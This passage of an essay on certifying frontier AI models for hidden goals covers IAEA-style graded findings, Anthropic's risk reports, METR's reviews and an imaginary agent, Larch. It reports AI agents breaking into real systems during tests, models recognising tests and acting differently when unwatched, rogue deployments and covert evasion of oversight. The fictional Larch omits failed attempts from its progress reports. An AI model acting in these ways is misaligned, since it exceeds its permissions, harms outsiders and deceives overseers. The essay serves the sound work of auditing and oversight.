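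Organisations can be this ignorant even about ordinary faults. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers found the problem in the access logs and fixed it, but kept no official record because no rule required one. The university had invited the auditor in and wasn't hiding anything.

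This difference also weakens an AI finding, but it can help auditors. A developer that does not know whether its system hides dangerous goals has less reason to obstruct them than a government guarding a secret, and may share its training records willingly. That could change once its staff find something embarrassing. August writes that teams at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Whistleblowers could be valuable in such a case because some staff would already know about the problem.

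On the other hand, auditors can copy a model, which they can't do with a country. They can run thousands of copies at once, rerun one from the same starting point with a single word changed, or look inside it while it runs. They can also store a copy and examine it years later with better tools. Auditing games depend on such copies, and the IAEA has no equivalent way to measure its chance of detecting a secret plant. Copying therefore strengthens an AI finding considerably, even though planted goals may be easier to find than real ones. However, results from different copies are not independent, because if one copy recognises a test, the others probably will too.

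Developers have commercial reasons to restrict this kind of access. Baker and colleagues suggest running audits on secured hardware that releases only the results, and AISI has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. Openly released models pose another problem. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) warned that little can stop them from spreading, and that users can cheaply remove their safeguards with extra training. A finding about the original model would not cover those altered copies.

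The yearly cycle suits nuclear inspection because even the routes the IAEA classes as near term can take up to two years. AI models change much faster. AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by November Anthropic had moved to version 5.1 and then 5.2. If a developer released a model in January 2026 and replaced it in May, a finding on the IAEA's timetable would come out in June 2027, thirteen months after the replacement. Evidence about the old model might not apply to the new one.

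The speed of change thus greatly weakens a yearly finding, but a finding about one version of a model would hold up better over time than one about a country. A government can start a secret programme the day after inspectors leave. The numbers that make up a trained model stay the same until someone changes them, so evidence about what training put into them does not go out of date just because time passes. The model's behaviour can still change if the developer gives it new instructions, tools or a memory.

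### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage argues that such an agency would need to know where the largest data centres are, inspect them for missing chips or stolen models, and audit the models against agreed standards. Nearly everyone would also have to trust its experts to establish facts without favouring a side. Brundage thinks computing is easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. He also thinks governments could agree on minimum standards, since hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to build.

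But Brundage was writing in June 2025, during the bombing of Iran. He argues that the IAEA had good access and credibility, and that almost nobody doubted its main conclusions, yet this did not prevent a war. Iran later accused the agency of bias, which suggests that credibility may not survive a conflict.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can observe large-scale enrichment much more easily than a decision to build a weapon. With AI, they might track the ten largest data centres but fail to notice that a company had disabled a crucial safety feature. The Iran deal aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, whereas some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or less. Hidden goals are also part of this problem, because nobody can see them from outside a data centre. Brundage hopes that AI auditors could eventually work fast enough to help,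 though he says no one knows which risks they could help with.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, gives more attention to enforcement and compares the IAEA with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both give governments facts they could not easily get elsewhere but depend on powerful states to act on them. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for breaking the chemical weapons ban, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council. When the United States determined in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, no official OPCW investigation followed. Wasil concludes that AI agreements should be designed to last only long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems.

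Some critics reject the comparison altogether. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that the two technologies are too different. Stewart (2023), a non-proliferation specialist, also doubts the model in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the fullest case against the nuclear model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. AI also has no ingredient that governments can withhold the way they can withhold enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many to China, rival manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. A country either has a nuclear weapon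 or does not, whereas the benefits of AI increase by degrees. Horowitz and Kahn would rather strengthen standards and existing regulators, citing aviation and medicines regulators as models.

These are strong objections to a permanent system for stopping the spread of AI, and Baker and colleagues partly accept them, since they expect inspections to work only for a time. The objections apply less to a finding about hidden goals, because a certifier could examine the declared models of a few leading developers without controlling the world's chips. The alternatives that Horowitz and Kahn prefer also include official findings, such as a medicines regulator's decision to approve a drug on the basis of evidence. The gradual nature of AI's benefits is still a problem, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to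 need certification.

Several proposals would give an international body a narrower or quite different role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests an agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules based on computing. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers a single international project with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Such a project would require less intrusive monitoring but could erode national sovereignty. The paper concludes that it is too soon to choose.

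At least one company that the agency would inspect supports the idea. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that countries need common standards to compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He added that companies should not train models without a strong case that the models will stay under human control.

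In October Altman told his staff that he leaned towards an agency like the IAEA. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the remarks. According to Huxiu, the alternatives were a merger of the leading laboratories or one company getting so far ahead that it could stop the others. Altman opposed the last option, but he also said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to agree.

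OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up their own standards body, which Huxiu expected to start around the end of the year. They had not decided whether it would test models itself, as the IAEA takes its own samples, or leave testing to others.

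## What a graded, renewable finding on AI would contain

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are still deciding what their standards body will do, but Anthropic already publishes graded judgments about its own models. The first came in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic has since graded newer models in similar terms.

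| Date | Models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |
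| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic plans to publish a full report every three to six months, according to its February *Risk Report* (2026). It adds shorter assessments when it has a new model. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for example, it graded Mythos Preview and admitted errors in its own procedures.

The grades "low" and "very low" are easy to confuse. The document describing Mythos 5 originally gave the risk as "low" in its summary but "very low" in its detailed section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. Less than two months later, the company raised the grade to "low", and anyone who had read only the uncorrected summary would have noticed no change. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on such documents, thinks the company collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. He adds in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026)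 that most of the resulting decisions are good, and he tentatively accepts the latest grade.

The August change followed several cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September Anthropic explained that the new grade reflected greater uncertainty. During tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after testers told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic found three such cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering material for METR in August, its staff found a fourth case in transcripts the search had missed. They then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

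In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system during a test. This weakens METR's (2026) judgment, made in early 2026, that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents, but Anthropic had not yet noticed the break-in.

### The argument behind the grade

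Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs write safety cases to persuade regulators that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They start with one overall claim and divide it into smaller claims that would together establish it, until each of the smallest is supported by evidence that someone can check. A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim and see which conclusions depend on it.

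Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has this form. Anthropic counts only catastrophic harm, and separates misalignment it already knows about from two unknown kinds. For each kind,

risk = chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards would miss.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about its chance or harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
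|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive, showing in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent, showing only in conditions that tests could miss | Expected harm is low | Likely |

A goal that a model pursues only when it is sure nobody is testing it belongs in the last row. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is not much reassured by the label "context-dependent" for such misalignment, because it could be at least as dangerous as pervasive misalignment. Anthropic is less confident about this row than about the one above.

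Most of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (skill at secretly evading oversight). The evidence is that, when tested, they were poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. By December, AISI was seeing some of these abilities grow in newer models, so the August argument does not automatically apply to them.

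Anthropic also claims that its list of eight pathways to catastrophe is sufficient. The list includes sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and escaping from the company's computers. Mowshowitz objects that a developer who lists eight dangers and prepares for each has learned little about a danger it did not expect. The objection seems right. The IAEA also works from a list of routes, but its list is short because few routes are physically possible.

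In the August report, Anthropic acknowledges such weaknesses. It warns of covert capabilities, and also that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as the models grow, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The report also includes a review by Claude, the model under assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that developers who know what they will measure may end up training models to do well on the measurement.

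### Outside reviews and the IAEA's standard

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot and has sometimes disagreed with them. Even when it accepted the grade for Opus 4.6, it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed more with Anthropic's grading of the risk that its models will dangerously speed up research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found in early 2026 that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

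The terms of these reviews vary widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, though it removed nothing. For the November review, METR saw extensive private data. Anthropic could still remove private information, but METR could disclose any removal and whether any finding depended on the missing information.

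In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, but its public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about revocable authority is harder to answer. The IAEA can also lose access, as it has in Iran, but a government that denies it access breaks a treaty, while Anthropic would at most break a contract.

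OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta took part in a joint assessment by METR covering a month in February and March 2026. METR considered whether AI agents could start rogue deployments, in which they run without the company's permission. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026) summarises METR's finding that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. METR did not consider indirect ways in which AI could undermine human control. The assessment is more independent than a company's own report, but it covers only one kind of danger over one month.

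| | Broader conclusion | Anthropic's risk reports | METR's reviews of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An international agency | The developer | An outside non-profit |
| Access | Rights under two agreements | The developer's own models and records | Whatever Anthropic grants |
| Scope | All nuclear material in a state | Catastrophic harm from named models | The part of the report under review |
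| What the grades measure | How much the finding covers | How large the risk is | – |
| Expiry | Lapses each year unless the agency draws it again | Stands until Anthropic revises it | No renewal unless METR reviews again |

A safety case is a format that a developer, a regulator or an outside body could use, and it does not by itself provide independence, access rights or an expiry date. Anthropic's Summer 2025 pilot shows why an expiry rule is useful. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant its assessment to apply to future models as well, within a specified scope.

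### Three possible findings

A better finding could combine the IAEA's separate grades and automatic lapse with the open argument of a safety case. In the illustration below, which is built from the IAEA's wording, a hypothetical official certifier issues findings that each cover one exact version of a model, together with the instructions, tools and memory the developer gives it.

The certifier draws no conclusion if it lacks the access it needs, for instance to a copy of the model without safeguards or to the developer's incident records. It would then publish this sentence:

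> The certifier draws no conclusion about [model] because [the developer refused / circumstances outside the developer's control prevented] [the missing access].

This wording does not mean that the model is dangerous. Unlike the IAEA's standard phrases, it distinguishes a developer that is hiding records from one that lost them in a fire.

The middle finding resembles the IAEA's conclusion about declared material. The certifier can reach it only after running tests of its own choosing, reading the incident records and resolving every anomaly in the tests or the records.

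> The certifier found no indication of dangerous conduct by [model] in the tests listed here. It is still evaluating whether the model has hidden goals, because [reason].

The reason might be incomplete training records, an unexplained result, or available methods that are too weak. The sentence does not cover situations that the tests left out, or what the model would do if it were sure nobody was watching.

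For the strongest finding, the certifier must also meet these conditions:

- It has examined the model's behaviour, training records and internal workings, and has rerun random parts of the training to check the records.
- The model behaves almost the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test, a property that cheema calls evaluation invariance.
- In a blind trial on 40 altered copies of the model, auditors found at least 16 of 20 planted goals and wrongly accused at most one of 20 copies that had received only harmless extra training.
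- It has explained every anomaly in any of this evidence.

> In all the evidence available up to [date], the certifier found no indication that [model], used as described here, has hidden goals. In a blind trial, the same methods found [number] of 20 planted goals.

Unlike the IAEA, the AI certifier should say only that it found "no indication" of a hidden goal, because auditors have nothing like material accounting to support saying that none exists. It should publish the trial result so that readers can judge how likely the audit was to find a hidden goal.

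Even the strongest finding would not cover carelessness, misuse by people, or later versions of the model. Mowshowitz relays AI safety researcher Nate Soares's point that an AI could do harm without any bad aim, for example by being sloppy about the other agents it starts. If the certifier discovered a hidden goal, it would report the facts to a regulator, much as the IAEA's Secretariat reports to the Board, and would issue none of these sentences. The regulator would decide what to do.

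The strongest finding would lapse after six months. It would lapse sooner if the developer trained the model further, gave it new tools or memory, or learned that the model could do much more than the auditors had assumed. A serious incident would also reopen the finding. The time limit is useful even if the model has not changed, because auditors can apply newer methods to a stored copy.

### One model from first finding to lapse

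Larch 1 is an imaginary programming agent. In March, after two months of tests, the certifier issues the middle finding and explains that it is still reading the training records. One anomaly is that Larch leaves failed attempts out of its progress reports. The records describe an exercise that rewarded short reports. Auditors retrain a copy without that reward and the omissions almost stop, so they list the habit as a known fault with an ordinary cause.

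In the blind trial the auditors find 17 of the 20 planted goals and wrongly accuse one of the 20 clean copies. The certifier issues the strongest finding in June. How much should it reassure anyone? Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance beforehand that Larch had a hidden goal, and that real goals are as easy to find as planted ones. The audit would then miss a real goal 15 per cent of the time and clear an innocent model 95 per cent of the time, so the chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit is

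(0.05 × 0.15) ÷ (0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent.

If half of real goals are undetectable, the audit misses 57.5 per cent of them, and the chance falls only to 3.1 per cent. The trial does not show which of these assumptions is closer to the truth. It is also small, so finding 17 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate between about 62 and 97 per cent.

In August the developer lets Larch send email and keep notes between tasks. Nobody has retrained the model, so the evidence about its training still applies, but the certifier has to repeat the behavioural tests with the new tools and examine the model's activations during those tests. For five weeks the version with the new tools has the middle finding, while the version without them keeps the strongest one. The new tests produce no evidence of dangerous goals, and in September the certifier extends the strongest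 finding to the version with the tools.

In November the developer trains the model further to produce Larch 1.1, which can solve much harder problems without writing anything down and more often recognises when it is being tested. In a new blind trial, auditors find only 9 of 20 planted goals. The certifier has discovered nothing bad about Larch 1.1, but it can issue only the middle finding, and it gives the weakness of the audit methods as the reason. The developer can return to Larch 1, whose finding lasts until December. If it had reduced its own monitoring after the June finding, as the IAEA usually reduces inspections under integrated safeguards, it should restore that monitoring before using the new version.

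### Who could issue it

The certifier would need legal rights of access, technical skill and independence from developers. No existing body clearly has all three.

The European Commission is strongest on legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, The Next Web, 2026). Article 92 lets the Commission request access to models through software interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Its power over unreleased models such as Model 2 is less certain. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the tests in which companies' agents broke into outside systems (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, The Next Web, 2026).

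In 2028, Illinois will become the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit may suit a company's procedures, but to support a finding about a model like Larch, auditors would also have to return whenever the developer made a major change.

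AISI has relevant technical skill and has published unwelcome results. During AISI's cybersecurity testing of Mythos 5, the model's actions affected outsiders in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, but has since stopped doing this. A certifier that tests dangerous models can itself cause harm, so it would need strict rules for its own laboratory.

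The most practical arrangement would be for a public institute to do the audits using a regulator's access rights. It would need a copy of the model on secured hardware, earlier versions saved during training, the training data and records, incident logs and interviews with staff. Evaluators working inside the company could warn the institute of changes between audits. The developer could ask it to withhold trade secrets, but should have no veto over the finding.

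### Ending a monopoly on advanced AI

The most difficult use of such a finding would be to end an international project's exclusive right to build advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes such a project. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block everyone else's training runs above a set size, which the paper suggests should be 10²⁴ calculations. The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and expand their abilities slowly if it could prove them safe. Otherwise, it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

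Hausenloy and colleagues explain when the consortium should stop, but give no test for when others may start again. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, envisages innovation once world leaders and AI experts determine that it would be safe and beneficial. A certifier's finding could serve as that determination.

The best reason to let it do so is that a monopoly without an agreed end could last forever. The consortium's staff and its most powerful members would benefit from keeping it, and could always name another risk to study first. A test agreed in advance would limit their discretion, and countries outside would have more reason to accept the ban if they knew how it could end. A fixed date would be simpler, but in Iran's case restrictions expired on schedule while inspectors still had unanswered questions.

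However, the finding would cover only the consortium's models, and ending the monopoly would let other developers train new ones by other methods. Evan Hubinger, who reviewed Anthropic's pilot report internally, drew a similar distinction between present and future models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thought most models of the time were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

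The risk would also grow with the number of developers. Suppose ten developers each released a model with the strongest finding, and each model still had the 3.1 per cent chance of a hidden goal from the Larch example. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one model had a hidden goal would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰, or about 27 per cent. With the more hopeful figure of 0.8 per cent, it would be about 8 per cent. The decision would also be hard to reverse, because a certifier that let a finding about one model lapse could not restore a monopoly after other developers had trained comparable models and perhaps published them.

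The consortium's incentives would also be the reverse of Iran's, because it would keep its monopoly until there was a favourable finding. It could withhold a few records, and the certifier would then have to report that it lacked access.

These objections are strong enough that the finding should not decide the matter alone. It could still be one of several requirements:

- Several successive models, each more capable than the last, have received the strongest finding.
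- Auditors have passed blind trials on models built by different methods, including those that newcomers are likely to use.
- Inspectors can detect large unreported training runs.
- Each newcomer must obtain the finding for its own model before using it.

Once the consortium met the first three conditions, member states would have to vote within six months on raising the limit for everyone else. If they refused, they would publish their reasons and vote again each year. Governments should make this choice because auditors have no special authority to decide how much risk to accept. If the consortium obstructed the certifier, member states could replace its managers, so withholding records would no longer be a safe way to keep the monopoly.

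The states could also raise the limit in steps, beginning with models no more capable than those the consortium had already built. After each step, auditors would examine the newcomers' models before the states considered another increase. This would preserve part of the monopoly for longer, and some developers would object that the consortium was still ahead of them. But a mistake at an early step would involve less capable models, and the states could stop before allowing stronger ones.
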